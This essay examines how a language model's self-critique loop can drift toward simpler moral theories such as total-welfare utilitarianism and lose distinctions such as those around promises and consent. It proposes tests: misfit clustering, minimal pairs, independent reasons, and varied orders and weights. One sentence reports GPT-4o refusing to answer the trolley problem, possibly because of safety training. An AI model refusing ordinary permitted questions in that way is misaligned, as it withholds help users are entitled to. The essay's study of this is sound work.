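Ross would reject the figure of 1 in 64 because it gives each duty only an even chance of being genuine, as if it were an open question whether injuring people counts against an act. He thought that the basic duties are self-evident to a mature person who attends to them, as a mathematical axiom is. If a pluralist gives each of the six duties a 90 per cent chance of being genuine, the whole list has a 53 per cent chance, compared with 10 per cent for any one of the monist's features. The monist can fairly reply that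 the 90 per cent figure assumes most of what is in dispute, but beginning with no idea whether injuring people is wrong is also a large assumption.

Whether to expect moral truth to be simple depends partly on what kind of truth it is. According to Zhao, philosophers who think that moral facts belong to the natural world tend to expect simple explanations, because such explanations have done well in science. Those who think that morality is a separate domain lack this reason to expect simplicity, and many of them reject unified theories. The philosopher Michael Huemer respects intuitions but is willing to revise many of them, because he thinks that bias and the framing of a question often distort them.

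Monists also point out that keeping promises, returning kindnesses and telling the truth all tend to make people's lives go better, which would be a strange coincidence if these duties had nothing to do with welfare. This argument does not depend on counting possibilities. It may also explain the judgments that don't fit the monists' theory. Because keeping promises usually does good, parents teach children to keep them without calculating the consequences, and the habit persists in the rare case where breaking one would do slightly more good. If this is right, J3 comes from applying a useful habit outside the conditions that make it useful.

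This is a good explanation of how people could come to believe J3 if J3 were false. But parents would also teach children to keep promises if promises mattered in themselves, so the explanation fits both views. It is also not very surprising that duties to other people usually benefit them. To show that J3 is a mistake, a monist needs evidence that would be unlikely if promises mattered in themselves, such as a finding that people's confidence in J3 collapses once they fully accept that nobody will lose trust. Without such evidence, a model's explanation of J3 as a habit is no reason to give up the judgment.

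### If there are no moral facts

The argument from simplicity to truth assumes that there are moral facts for a theory to match. Zhao calls this assumption realism, a term he uses broadly enough to include facts that depend on human minds. Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths in any demanding sense. Some think that moral claims express attitudes, such as disapproval of cruelty. Zhao argues that anti-realists may have no justification for trading judgments for simplicity, and he considers several justifications they might offer.

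One reason to prefer a simpler theory is convenience, since a single principle may be easier to use than many separate duties. Zhao replies that ordinary moral judgment is usually quick and effortless, whereas a utilitarian may have to work out the consequences of many possible acts. Also, a theory's ease of use does not even slightly support a moral belief, such as the belief that it is permissible to kill one person to save five. And if simplicity is only a convenience, we cannot say how much of it makes up for a lost judgment. We could use it to choose between theories that fit our judgments equally well, but perhaps for nothing more.

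The point about effort applies less to language models, which can work through consequences quickly. A developer may also prefer a model with one principle because its behavior is easier to predict and check. That can be a good reason to make the model follow certain rules, but it doesn't justify training it to treat a surgeon's killing a patient for organs as permissible, because a rule against such killing is at least as easy to check.

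Other anti-realists simply like their values to be unified. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett said he pursued general principles out of a wish to be "whole and interconnected". Zhao objects that morality makes demands on other people, so someone with a taste for tidy theories should not condemn others because of that taste, just as one person should not insist on a film when everyone else in the group wants to go to the park. The objection seems especially relevant to an AI model with many users, since few of them share a philosopher's liking for unity.

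Quasi-realists are anti-realists who treat moral claims as expressions of attitude but hope to keep talk of moral truth. They might use the calculation above if attitudes came in degrees of confidence that obeyed the laws of probability. Zhao doubts that they do. A person who disapproves of murder more strongly than of theft thinks murder is worse, not that it is more certain to be wrong.

He does not claim to have considered every possible defence. He also allows anti-realists to make local repairs, for example when two judgments conflict in a troublesome way or when someone relies on a distinction that she rejects on reflection. A developer who does not want to take sides on realism could therefore ask a model to make repairs like these, but would need a further argument for telling it to give up judgments whenever a simpler theory is available.

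### When the majority pattern is the error

Even if there are moral facts, most of a person's judgments may be wrong in the same way, like measurements taken with a badly placed ruler. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a slaveholder whose intuitions about when a gentleman must help someone being whipped all fit a principle based on skin colour. Suppose he has one other intuition, that he ought to help an enslaved man he has known since childhood. If he revises whatever does not fit the principle, he will give up the only sound judgment he has.

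Kagan's view favours simpler theories, because he thinks we should reject "dangling" distinctions as arbitrary. A distinction dangles if people treat it as morally relevant but cannot explain why by appeal to a more general one. Skin colour is an example. Kagan thinks the distinction between doing harm and allowing it also dangles, and he uses this in an argument for always bringing about the best outcome. Someone who accepts the argument would have no reason to keep J2, the judgment that a surgeon must not kill a patient for organs, if J2 depends on that distinction.

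Zhao gives several reasons to resist the general rule. Most people still accept the distinctions between doing and allowing and between friends and strangers after failing to derive them from anything deeper. They also think someone who lets another person drown is callous or cowardly, while someone who drowns another person is a monster. They may well be surer of this than of any rule against dangling distinctions. Explanations also have to stop somewhere, as Kagan says. The theory that we should produce the best outcome rests on the distinction between the best outcome and worse ones, which Kagan treats as basic.

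In a self-critique loop, a critic could ask a model to justify each of its distinctions, and the model will eventually run out of reasons. If the critic deletes every distinction that the model cannot derive from another, it will delete the ones behind J2 to J6. It will keep total welfare only if it never asks why more welfare is better than less. A fair critic would have to accept some distinctions without further support and explain why it chose those.

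The slaveholder's principle is wrong because he has no evidence that skin colour affects how much a whipping hurts or whether a person minds being enslaved, and he has plenty of evidence that it doesn't. He also profits from slavery, so his judgments fail one of Rawls's conditions for considered judgments. Neither problem depends on how many principles he has, and he could make his view even simpler by deciding that nobody deserves help.

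### Debunking some judgments and sparing others

A debunking argument is an attempt to discredit a judgment by showing that it comes from an unreliable process. Joshua Greene, who recommends utilitarianism as a common currency, used brain imaging to study responses to dilemmas like the footbridge case. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered pushing a man to his death than when they considered diverting a trolley with a lever. People also object less to killing the man if a switch drops him through a trapdoor. Greene infers that our reaction responds partly to the use of physical force at close range. Few people think on reflection that this matters much morally, so he concludes that we should give the reaction less weight.

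The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors could kill each other with their hands but not with levers, so they evolved a strong aversion only to killing by hand. Singer argues that how long humans have been able to kill in a certain way has no moral importance, so we should disregard the aversion and count the lives.

Arguments like these can provide an independent reason to distrust a judgment, which a theory's neatness does not. They can also greatly change the earlier calculation. The table assumed independent errors, so five wrong judgments would be a remarkable coincidence. If all five come from one faulty source, they are in effect a single error, and the calculation favors the simpler theory once the chance of that error exceeds 14 per cent instead of 41.

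But aversion to violence could explain only J2. Breaking a promise or giving medicine to a better-off patient involves no physical force, and J5, on respecting a patient's refusal, usually limits the use of force. Even J2 may have a different source. Zhao points out that philosophers disagree about why people reject pushing the man off the footbridge. People may reject it because it is a physical assault, because it uses the man as a means, or because it starts a new threat instead of redirecting an old one. Using someone as a means is not obviously irrelevant. A surgeon who had a machine kill the patient would still be using the patient's body to save the others, and most people would presumably still object.

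Evolution can explain both J4, the judgment that one may save one's own child over two strangers, and the judgments behind utilitarianism. It can explain J4 because parents who favoured their children left more descendants. Animals that avoid pain survive longer, which may be why pain seems bad to us. Groups whose members help one another do well, which may be why benefiting others seems good. So if an evolutionary origin discredits J4, it seems to discredit the judgments behind utilitarianism too.

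Singer can reply that evolution does not easily explain *impartial* concern, since natural selection is unlikely to make us care as much about distant strangers as about our own families. He therefore attributes this concern to reason. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, observe that Singer relies on intuitions himself, since he treats some basic moral principles as "rational intuitions". This objection is not decisive, because some intuitions may be better than others. But ruling out evolution does not show that impartial concern has a reliable source, since it could also come from an unreliable one, such as a religious upbringing or a liking for symmetry.

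The framing of a question also affects judgments about outcomes. Zhao mentions that people tend to consider a policy safe when told it has a 90 per cent chance of success, and risky when told it has a 10 per cent chance of failure. A model that distrusted only judgments about promises or consent because of such effects would be applying a double standard.

Every judgment has some cause, so a critic that looks for the causes of J2 to J6 will always find an explanation for each. If it never looks for the causes of J1, the judgment that one should save five people rather than one, the model will become less confident of everything except the importance of saving more people. Each round of criticism may seem reasonable by itself. The bias is in which judgments the critic investigates, and a developer who read only the critiques could miss it.

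Debunking arguments also apply less directly to language models than to people, because models learned their moral judgments from human writing and further training rather than evolving in small groups. They may have inherited unreliable judgments from people, and training may have added distortions of its own. GPT-4o's refusals to answer the trolley problem may be an example of such a distortion, if Himmelreich is right to blame safety training. Training could also have made a model too ready to add up lives. A developer would have to look at both tendencies to investigate this fairly.

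One response is to filter out suspect judgments before revision begins, as Rawls did with judgments people make when they are upset. But filters need justification too, and Beisbart and Brun report the objection that Rawls's filter already assumes a moral view, since distress may sometimes be a fitting response. They would prefer to include theories about the reliability of different sources in the revision itself. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, likewise argue that the method is stronger if its users examine distorted judgments instead of ignoring them from the start. In a self-critique loop, this would mean writing down the case against J2 so that a later round could challenge it.

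### The danger of keeping too much

Critics of reflective equilibrium have more often worried that people will give up too few judgments than too many. Beisbart and Brun mention the beliefs that animals have no moral standing and that homosexuality is unnatural. Many people have held such beliefs calmly and with nothing to gain, so the beliefs could meet at least some of Rawls's conditions for considered judgments. A self-critique loop that started from the common opinions of 1800 and carefully protected them would have preserved both beliefs.

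Simplifying a moral theory can correct mistakes as well as lose things of value. Jeremy Bentham, a utilitarian who thought that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, argued for protecting animals and against punishing homosexual acts when most people around him disagreed. His simple principle helped him reject prejudices that a more deferential thinker might have kept.

However, neither conclusion requires giving up plural values. Someone who accepts Ross's list of duties already has a duty not to injure others, and can extend it to animals after learning that they suffer. Such a person has to abandon a belief about who counts, or about what harms people, but can value promises, consent and gratitude as before.

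People often correct their moral views using knowledge from outside ethics. The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett discussed gamblers who think a number is more likely to come up if it has not done so for a long time. A gambler could adopt this as a principle, find that it fits all his bets, and be in perfect equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun reply that a person's views must also fit their background knowledge. Once the gambler accepts probability theory, he has to give up the principle, even though it is simple and matches his judgments. Beisbart and Brun add that no method can turn arbitrary starting points into sound conclusions. We can reasonably expect a method only to help people find beliefs that are unjustified given what else they know.

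Some loyalty to initial judgments is also necessary. *Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel, 2023), a thesis on the formal model, quotes the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who thought that the wish for coherence competes with the wish to change as little as possible. Harman wrote that we would reduce our beliefs to "the single Parmenidean thought that all is one" if we wanted only coherence, and would keep our opinions whatever the evidence if we wanted only to avoid change. Baumberger and Brun similarly describe equilibrium as a balance between a "conservative" pull from a person's starting views and a "progressive" pull from the goals of theorising.

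Beisbart and Brun limit how far the progressive pull should go. Anyone can reach equilibrium by picking a theory at random and changing every judgment to match, but they would then have changed the subject. Beisbart and Brun's example is a position that denies that promises have any normative force, which could hardly count as a theory of promises. A utilitarian might answer that her theory is about what to do, and that it does give promises weight because of their effects. A model that adopts her view has still abandoned its original question of how much promises matter beyond their effects.

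### Simulations of conservatism

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel tested the charge of conservatism by comparing the formal model described earlier with two deliberately conservative procedures. Streamlining finds the smallest set of the agent's judgments that implies all the others, makes that set the theory, and accepts whatever follows from it. Simplistic adaptation keeps the initial judgments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random. In case C, both procedures would keep all five initial judgments, whereas the formal model keeps only three.

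The comparison covered 11,250 set-ups, combining 225 sets of arguments, 25 sets of initial judgments and two settings of the weights. Freivogel measured how far the agent's judgments moved, how often inconsistencies survived, and how simple the result was. Under one setting, the model did worse than streamlining on movement, worse than simplistic adaptation on inconsistencies, and about as well as streamlining on simplicity. Under the other setting, it did better on all three measures. He concluded that reflective equilibrium is not too conservative, at least with suitable weights. The settings that did well generally gave heavy weight to account and systematicity.

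Other simulations suggest why. Freivogel ran the model on 276,000 set-ups to see which weights tend to produce a full equilibrium, in which the theory implies all of the agent's judgments and nothing else. When account had more weight than faithfulness, an average of 74 per cent of the end positions with the highest possible score were full equilibria. When account had the same weight or less, the average was 13 per cent. An agent that puts too much weight on its starting point often ends up with judgments that its theory does not explain.

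Such an agent may not even remove contradictions. *Consistency*, a chapter of Freivogel and Cacean's technical report, examines agents whose initial judgments contradict one another. In the original version of the model, about half of the best positions reached from such judgments were still inconsistent. Shifting weight from faithfulness to account and systematicity reduced that share. In the linear versions, the agent removed either every contradiction or none, depending on the tipping point between account and faithfulness.

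These results count against giving faithfulness more weight to prevent drift, because that would protect prejudices and contradictions as well as promises. But weighting systematicity heavily has a drawback too, because it favours theories with a single principle. *Extreme Values for Account, Systematicity, and Faithfulness*, another chapter of the same report, counts how often the best positions reach the maximum on each measure. In the original version of the model, under 12 per cent of them kept every initial judgment, while 73 per cent had a theory with a single principle. The latter share rose as systematicity gained weight.

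When Freivogel measures conservatism, he counts movement away from the initial judgments as a success, because critics had claimed that reflective equilibrium allows too little of it. Under the definition of systematizing drift, the same movement is a failure if the agent has no good reason for it. The sentences in his simulations have no moral content, so an agent that drops one may have overcome a prejudice or lost something like J3, and the results would look the same. The simulations show that reflective equilibrium can change a person's views substantially, but they cannot show that the changes are improvements.

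A single weight on faithfulness is too crude for this purpose because it protects "homosexuality is unnatural" as firmly as J3. Beisbart and Brun argue that some judgments must be credible independently of how well they fit with the rest, since coherence can strengthen credibility but not create it. The formal model does not include this independent credibility, and Freivogel thinks it is unclear where the numbers for each judgment would come from and when they should change.

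A self-critique loop could apply this idea without exact numbers. The developer could record how confident careful people are in each initial judgment, and let the model lower that confidence only if it finds that the judgment rests on a false belief or that people came to hold it in a faulty way. For example, learning that animals feel pain would give the model grounds to abandon the view that they have no moral standing. But the model could not abandon J3 just because it doesn't fit a simpler theory.

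## Tests that separate principled simplification from lost distinctions

A self-critique loop may leave a developer with a shorter theory and a list of abandoned judgments. The list may contain prejudices that were right to abandon, or judgments like J3, that a promise matters even when breaking it would do slightly more good. The developer cannot tell the two apart from coherence scores, but can look for a pattern in the abandoned judgments, compare cases that differ in one feature, ask for an independent reason for each change, repeat the loop under different conditions, and remove the side effects that let a theory reach familiar verdicts indirectly. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers have used versions of these tests for other purposes, but nobody seems to have tried them on a language model that was revising its own moral judgments.

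### What counts as a lost distinction

A moral distinction rests on a feature that some cases have and others lack, such as a promise or a patient's consent. A revised theory has lost a distinction if all of the following are true:

- According to the initial judgments, the feature makes a moral difference in at least some cases that are otherwise alike, even if total welfare is the same.
- According to the revised theory, the feature never makes a difference in such cases. It matters only if it affects something else, such as welfare.
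- The feature really is morally relevant.

A developer can check the first two conditions by questioning the model before and after revision. If both hold, the model has dropped the distinction, and the developer still has to decide whether it should have. The slaveholder who stops caring about skin colour loses nothing by dropping that distinction, because skin colour was never morally relevant.

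The table gives an example for each of four features. In every row, the two options produce the same total welfare, including side effects.

| Feature | The two options | A typical initial judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Give the last dose of a drug to a patient who accepts it, or to one who refuses it and would benefit equally | Treat the patient who accepts it |
| A promise | Give 100 units of good to Edward, to whom you promised them, or 100 units to James | Give them to Edward |
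| Doing or allowing harm | Leave a trolley heading for five people, or turn it towards five others | Leave it |
| Who bears a cost | Let the noise of a repair disturb the owner who ordered it, or disturb a neighbour just as much | Disturb the owner |

In all four rows, the two options are equally good under the principle "maximise total welfare". If a model's answers match the typical judgments before revision but rate the two options as equally good afterwards, the model has dropped all four distinctions.

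The trolley example comes from the philosopher Frances Kamm, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. She thinks a bystander clearly must not turn the trolley from five people to five others. If not harming people had no priority over helping them, the bystander could either turn the trolley or leave it on course.

Cases with equal totals can also detect small weights. A model that gives killing only a little extra weight might approve of the surgeon in J2, who kills one patient to save five, but it would still leave Kamm's trolley alone. A model biased toward inaction would also leave the trolley alone. The promise case in the table helps rule out that bias as the explanation, because giving the 100 units to either man requires action.

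The four features overlap. *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (1994) describes a strong presumption against shifting harm from one person to another, even when someone must suffer and the shift would reduce the amount of harm. It derives this presumption from the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. If that is right, a model that drops that distinction may also lose its reason not to shift harm onto bystanders, even if it never discusses them.

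A person can leave a consideration out of an answer without having lost it. Waggoner (2025), in *Idealization in Moral Understanding*, describes a couple, Sue and Joe, who are deciding whether Sue's ageing mother should move in. Joe considers only the mother's welfare and the strain on the marriage. Sue also considers the children's stress, her social life, and the effect of a meat-eating grandmother on a vegan household. Both correctly conclude that they should invite her. Waggoner argues that Joe may find it easier to do the right thing because he considers fewer reasons against it, although he can say less when a friend asks about the children.

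A model may be right to mention only the main reasons for a decision. To find out whether it has lost the others, a developer can change the case so that one of them matters more. For example, if a model is asked about a move that would make a child seriously ill and still ignores the child, it is not leaving the child out just to be brief.

### The pattern of misfits

A misfit is an initial judgment that the revised theory contradicts. Even a true theory will have some misfits, because people make mistakes. Both the number of misfits and what they have in common matter.

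Suppose a self-critique loop starts from 200 considered judgments, each with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent and the revised theory is correct, we should expect the theory to conflict with about 10 of the judgments, give or take 3. A theory that conflicts with 12 would pass a test that only counts conflicts. If those 12 are spread across promises, medicine, family, property and several other topics, they look like ordinary errors.

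But suppose that 30 of the 200 cases turn on consent. If the 12 misfits were spread at random, about 2 would be among those 30. If 11 are, the theory contradicts 37 per cent of the judgments about consent and less than 1 per cent of the rest. The probability of at least 11 being there by chance is less than one in 500 million. So although 12 misfits in 200 cases is an unremarkable total, the theory has almost certainly stopped treating consent as the initial judgments did.

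Rare features are easier to overlook. If only eight of the 200 cases concern gratitude, a model could reverse its verdict on all eight and still have fewer misfits than we would expect from error alone. The developer should collect enough cases about each feature in advance, rather than rely on the proportion found in ordinary conversation.

Machine-learning researchers look for similar patterns in the mistakes of systems that classify images or other data. As *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains, a model can perform well overall and still do badly on a slice, a group of examples with something in common. *Domino* (2022) counts performance on a slice as degraded if it falls below performance on all other examples by more than a chosen margin. Coherence matters as well as the error rate, because anyone can get a high error rate by grouping random mistakes. *Where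 Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) notes that such a group is unlikely to be coherent.

This research suggests three precautions for moral judgments. The first is to hold some judgments back from the loop. *Error Slice Discovery* uses separate validation data because models usually fit their training data so well that their remaining mistakes there are a poor guide to their mistakes on new cases. A theory that a loop builds around 200 judgments may also fit those judgments better than it fits others.

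Another precaution is to write new cases after finding a cluster. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that an automatically discovered slice can mislead, because a model that does badly on it often does not do badly on the full set of examples of that concept. The 11 misfits about consent might all involve surgery. Before concluding that the model has dropped consent, the developer should try cases about research, photographs, borrowed property and sex.

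Finally, the developer can check whether the test works by planting a fault. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) adds artificial marks to medical data to create groups on which the model's true performance is known. A developer could train a copy of a model to ignore consent, mix its verdicts with ordinary errors, and see whether the test detects that consent is missing. If it doesn't, a clean result on the real model is weak evidence that no distinction was lost.

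The choice of a 5 per cent error rate is still open to challenge. A reader of *Minimal Morality*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, objected that there can be errors only if there is an objectively right answer. The developer can avoid part of this problem by measuring how often careful people change their verdict when they see the same case reworded. This rate reflects carelessness and doubt but misses errors people make consistently.

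A critic could also excuse more misfits by assuming a higher error rate. Hanson, in *Why health is not special*, argues that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the simpler the principles we should prefer, though he adds that this need not take us as far as utilitarianism. With an error rate of 30 per cent, even 60 misfits would be unsurprising. But if they fell at random, only about 9 would concern consent. If they included all 30 judgments about consent, the pattern would still need an explanation. The topics of the misfits are therefore better evidence than their number.

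Anyone who sorts misfits in enough ways will find a cluster by chance. The chance that 5 or more of 12 random misfits concern consent is about 2 per cent. If the developer checks ten features, each as common as consent, the chance that at least one appears in 5 or more misfits could be as high as 20 per cent. The developer can reduce this risk by listing the features before the loop runs or by confirming a cluster with new cases.

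A genuine cluster of misfits does not prove that the model made a mistake. In his philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) recommends judging moral views by the entire classes of judgments they get right or wrong, rather than by a few counterexamples. He also says we should be especially suspicious of judgments that fit the pattern of a known bias. If the misfits all concern animal pain, for example, the initial judgments may be wrong.

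When the test finds a cluster, the loop should stop treating its members as separate errors. It should provisionally restore the judgments, state the feature they share, and consider that feature as a possible principle, because one principle that accounts for 11 misfits is much easier to defend than 11 exceptions. Scattered misfits do not justify new principles. *Moral Overfitting* compares the mistake of adding one for each to fitting a scientific model too closely to its data.

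### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two cases that differ in only one feature. The best-known example in ethics is from James Rachels, who used it in 1975 to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels expected readers to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. He concluded that when a typical killing is worse than a typical letting die, the difference must come from something else, such as the motive.

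A critic in a self-critique loop could use the same argument against almost any distinction by presenting two cases, getting the model to rate them as equally bad, and then deleting the feature that separates them. If that feature was the difference between doing and allowing harm, the model would lose one of the main reasons for J2.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to this kind of argument, even though he thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm is arbitrary. The argument assumes that if a feature matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. According to Kagan, this in turn assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each of its features. If features add up, one that contributes nothing in the bathroom contributes nothing anywhere. But they might combine in some other way, such as by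 multiplication.

The value of a thing often depends on what accompanies it. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, mentions a knife and fork, which are far more useful together than apart. The importance of consent also seems to depend on the situation. Asking first matters a great deal when you take someone's car, but hardly at all when you push someone out of the way of an oncoming car. A critic that tested consent only in emergencies would wrongly conclude that it never matters.

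Kagan also pointed out that another pair of cases can give the opposite result, with the killing seeming far worse than the letting die even though the cases again differ only in that respect. If one pair is enough to settle the question, the two pairs together prove a contradiction.

Schwarz defends additivity as a constraint on how we describe our values. Happiness may seem better in a virtuous person than in a vicious one, which looks like a failure of additivity. Schwarz would say the virtuous person's happiness is better because she has what she deserves. We can similarly replace "consent" with something more precise, such as permission to use what belongs to someone. This may be a good way to improve a list of principles, but it does not help the critic. When a pair shows no difference, the model may need to describe the feature better rather than delete it.

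Some pairs of cases also hide a real difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* cites Trammell's criticism that Smith's and Jones's malice is so overwhelming that our intuitions may not register any further difference between them. A further question can sometimes reveal it. Kamm imagines that we could revive the child by killing the man responsible. She thinks we could permissibly kill Smith but not Jones. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* uses a question about whether a bystander may intervene. It may be permissible to forcibly stop Maria from running Wilfred over, but not to force her to help him.

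The philosopher Warren Quinn thought that pairs like Rachels's measure the wrong thing, because the distinction between killing and letting die concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when unjustified. The police need less justification to enter your home than a stranger does, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an unjustified burglary. Comparing an unjustified killing with an unjustified letting die therefore can't show that the two are equally easy to justify. To test that, the developer would have to vary the benefit, for example by asking how many lives the agent must save before each act becomes acceptable.

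These objections make minimal pairs a poor basis for deleting a distinction, but the pairs can still show that a model has dropped one. The developer could write pairs for each feature in ten settings, leave out malicious characters, and ask the model the same questions before and after revision. Suppose a promise changes the model's answer in seven settings before revision and in none afterward. The model has then stopped giving promises any weight of their own, whether or not the effects of different features add up. If a promise still changes the answer in six settings, the revision may be a reasonable refinement.

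Keshmirian and colleagues used related pairs in the experiments described earlier, as did Himmelreich, but neither study compared a model's answers before and after the model revised its principles.

When the model no longer draws a distinction in any pair of cases that tests it, the next round should show the model both cases from a pair side by side, along with its earlier verdicts. The model must then either restore the distinction or give a reason for rejecting it that does more than repeat the new principle.

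### An independent reason for each change

A model can always explain away a judgment that its new theory contradicts. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill calls such an explanation an error theory and distinguishes two kinds. A defeating error theory gives independent grounds for thinking that an intuition is untrustworthy or that the belief it supports is false. A "mere just so story" only describes how the belief could be false. For example, you might be dreaming that you have a hand in front of you, but that possibility gives you no reason to doubt that the hand is there.

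Hill's example of a just-so story is Rachels's explanation of why people think killing is worse than letting die. News reports often describe horrible killings but seldom cases of letting die, and the few they do describe usually involve doctors with humane motives. Readers may therefore learn to see killing as worse. Hill accepts that this is possible, but the influence could also run the other way, since journalists may report killings because they know readers already think killing is worse.

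To apply the distinction in a loop, the developer would require a written reason for every abandoned judgment. A second model or a person would then read the judgment and the reason without seeing the new principle, and decide whether the reason lowers their confidence. Suppose the loop has dropped four judgments:

| Abandoned judgment | Reason the model gives | Does the reason stand alone? |
|---|---|---|
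| Animal pain does not matter | Animals suffer in much the same way as people do | Yes |
| A patient on the second page of a report needs help less | The order of the pages influenced the verdict | Yes |
| J3, keeping the promise | Breaking it would do more good | No, because it assumes that only the total matters |
| J5, respecting a refusal | Doctors may have taught people to respect refusals in order to avoid lawsuits | No, because it only describes a possible cause |

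The first two changes can stand. The loop should restore J3 and J5, but keep a record of the explanation about lawsuits in case someone finds evidence for it, such as much weaker respect for refusals in countries where patients rarely sue. That evidence would weaken J5 somewhat, although people in those countries might be the ones who are mistaken.

It is hard to decide what counts as an independent reason. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of psychological research, reports that people's verdicts on a case depend on the order in which they read it among other cases. It treats this as a sign of unreliability, but concedes that calling any factor irrelevant is already part of a moral theory, though some factors seem irrelevant on a very wide range of theories. This suggests a workable standard: a reason is independent enough if people who reject the new principle could accept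 it. Utilitarians and followers of Ross can agree that reading order is irrelevant, but followers of Ross would reject the claim that only total welfare matters.

Reasons from outside ethics can also be questioned. Baumberger and Brun describe background theories, such as theories about when our intuitions are untrustworthy, as independently justified only to a degree. An inquirer who relies on them may have to revise them later. A loop should therefore record which background theory it relied on to delete each judgment, so that it can restore the judgment if the theory fails.

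Hill's own error theory shows how contested these decisions can be. His opponent Kopeikin devised cases in which a coin toss alone determines whether someone kills or lets die, and many readers see no moral difference between killing and letting die in these cases. Hill replies that drawing attention to luck makes any two acts seem alike. He compares two drunk drivers who mount the same kerb, one of whom kills a family that happens to be standing there. Once we notice that only luck separates the drivers, their acts seem equally bad, even to people who think consequences matter. Kopeikin answers that the coin introduces moral luck only if killing is already worse than letting die.

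Hill accepts this and turns it into a useful objection. The coin cases will seem alike if killing and letting die are equivalent, but the emphasis on luck will make them seem alike even if killing is worse. The cases are therefore no evidence for either view. Hill is defending his own examples, and whether luck has this effect on everyone is an empirical question. But a developer can apply the same check to any argument in a self-critique loop by asking whether the critic would have made it even if the distinction were genuine.

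A model may also have a good reason to change a value even if it hasn't found a faulty intuition. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, suggest that a new value may improve on an old one by fixing an error or omission, or by explaining when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For instance, respect for the people we talk to may explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

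Edelman and colleagues judge improvement from the perspective of the person who holds the values, or of the moral community. Someone who cares about honesty and tact can recognise both in respect for others. A utilitarian could claim that total welfare unites promises and beneficence in the same way, since it specifies when to keep a promise and when to break it. But a person who thinks promises matter in themselves will not recognise that view in a theory that gives them no such importance.

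### Other orders and other weights

If a principle is a good summary of the initial judgments, the loop should reach it regardless of the order in which the model considers the cases. To test this, the developer can start several copies of the model from the same judgments, give each copy the cases in a different random order, and compare the results. If 12 of 20 copies end with total welfare, 5 with "never harm anyone" and 3 with a list of duties, then the order of the cases determined the results, rather than the arguments.

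The developer also needs to vary the instructions, for example by asking some copies for the shortest adequate theory, asking others to preserve as many judgments as possible, and giving the rest no guidance about length. If the copies arrive at total welfare again only when the prompt asks for brevity, the result is better evidence about the prompt's effect than about ethics.

Beisbart and colleagues carried out this kind of check on their formal model. The weights they used in their four examples lie within a larger region of weights that gives identical results, apart from the random choice in case C. They also proved that if several settings of the weights lead to the same best positions, so does every average of those settings. A researcher who finds the same best positions at a few widely separated settings therefore knows that the settings between them lead to those positions too.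 Language models have no similar guarantee, since a small change in wording may have a large effect.

Their examples also suggest varying the initial judgments. In case D, the agent starts as in case C, except that it accepts not-s6 instead of s6. This change removes the tie, so the agent always ends with s1 as its principle and drops only s7. A developer could leave out one judgment, or one group of judgments, at a time and see whether the loop still reaches the same principle. If the result depends on a single judgment, the developer should examine that judgment closely before accepting the theory.

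Some weights suit a task better than others, so disagreement between runs is not always a warning. Baumberger and Brun compare two uses of a computer model of social segregation. A researcher who wants to understand the basic mechanism needs a simple model that covers many cases, while one who wants to predict segregation in a particular area needs a model detailed enough to make that prediction. Similarly, a hospital may want a short rule for the first minutes of an emergency, but that does not make brevity a good aim for a general assistant's whole moral outlook. The developer should choose the range of weights to test based on the loop's purpose, before seeing which theory each setting produces.

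Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the copies share their training. If the texts they learned from present utilitarian arguments as unusually rigorous, all 20 copies may end with total welfare for that reason, so their agreement should not count as 20 independent results. Using models from different developers helps somewhat, but those models have learned from many of the same texts. Returning in every run shows that a principle is stable, but the developer still needs to examine the cases it does not fit.

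If the runs produce competing principles, the loop should not adopt any of them or train a model on them. It can keep the judgments that survived every run and return the rest to their initial status. None of the experiments described earlier included these steps.

### Removing the indirect effects

A welfare theory can support J3 on grounds of trust. It can also support J2, because people would avoid hospitals if surgeons killed patients, and J5, because overriding one refusal sets a precedent for overriding others. A model that has adopted the theory may therefore pass the misfit test easily.

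To find out why it gives those verdicts, the developer can weaken the side effects step by step. In the example of Edward and James, keeping a promise produces 100 units of good and breaking it produces 101. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if people discover the broken promise, the lost trust removes 5 units of good. Breaking the promise then produces 101 − 5p units on average, where p is the probability of discovery.

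| Probability of discovery | Value of breaking the promise | Verdict on welfare alone | Verdict if breaking a promise also counts as 10 units of bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.5 | Keep it | Keep it |
| 20% | 100 | Either | Keep it |
| 10% | 100.5 | Break it | Keep it |
| 0% | 101 | Break it | Keep it |

A model that changes its verdict near 20 per cent is probably counting only welfare. If its verdict never changes, it may be giving weight to the promise itself, or it may be relying on an effect that the developer has not removed, such as that breaking the promise would make you a less reliable person. The developer should therefore ask the model what effects it expects, remove any that remain, and repeat the question. A model that gives a new side effect whenever its verdict is challenged may be inventing reasons for something it values directly.

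The same method works for the other two judgments. The developer can stipulate for J2 that everyone will believe the patient died naturally, and for J5 that the patient has no relatives and the doctor is about to retire. In each case, the developer then checks whether the model still objects to the act and, if so, on what grounds.

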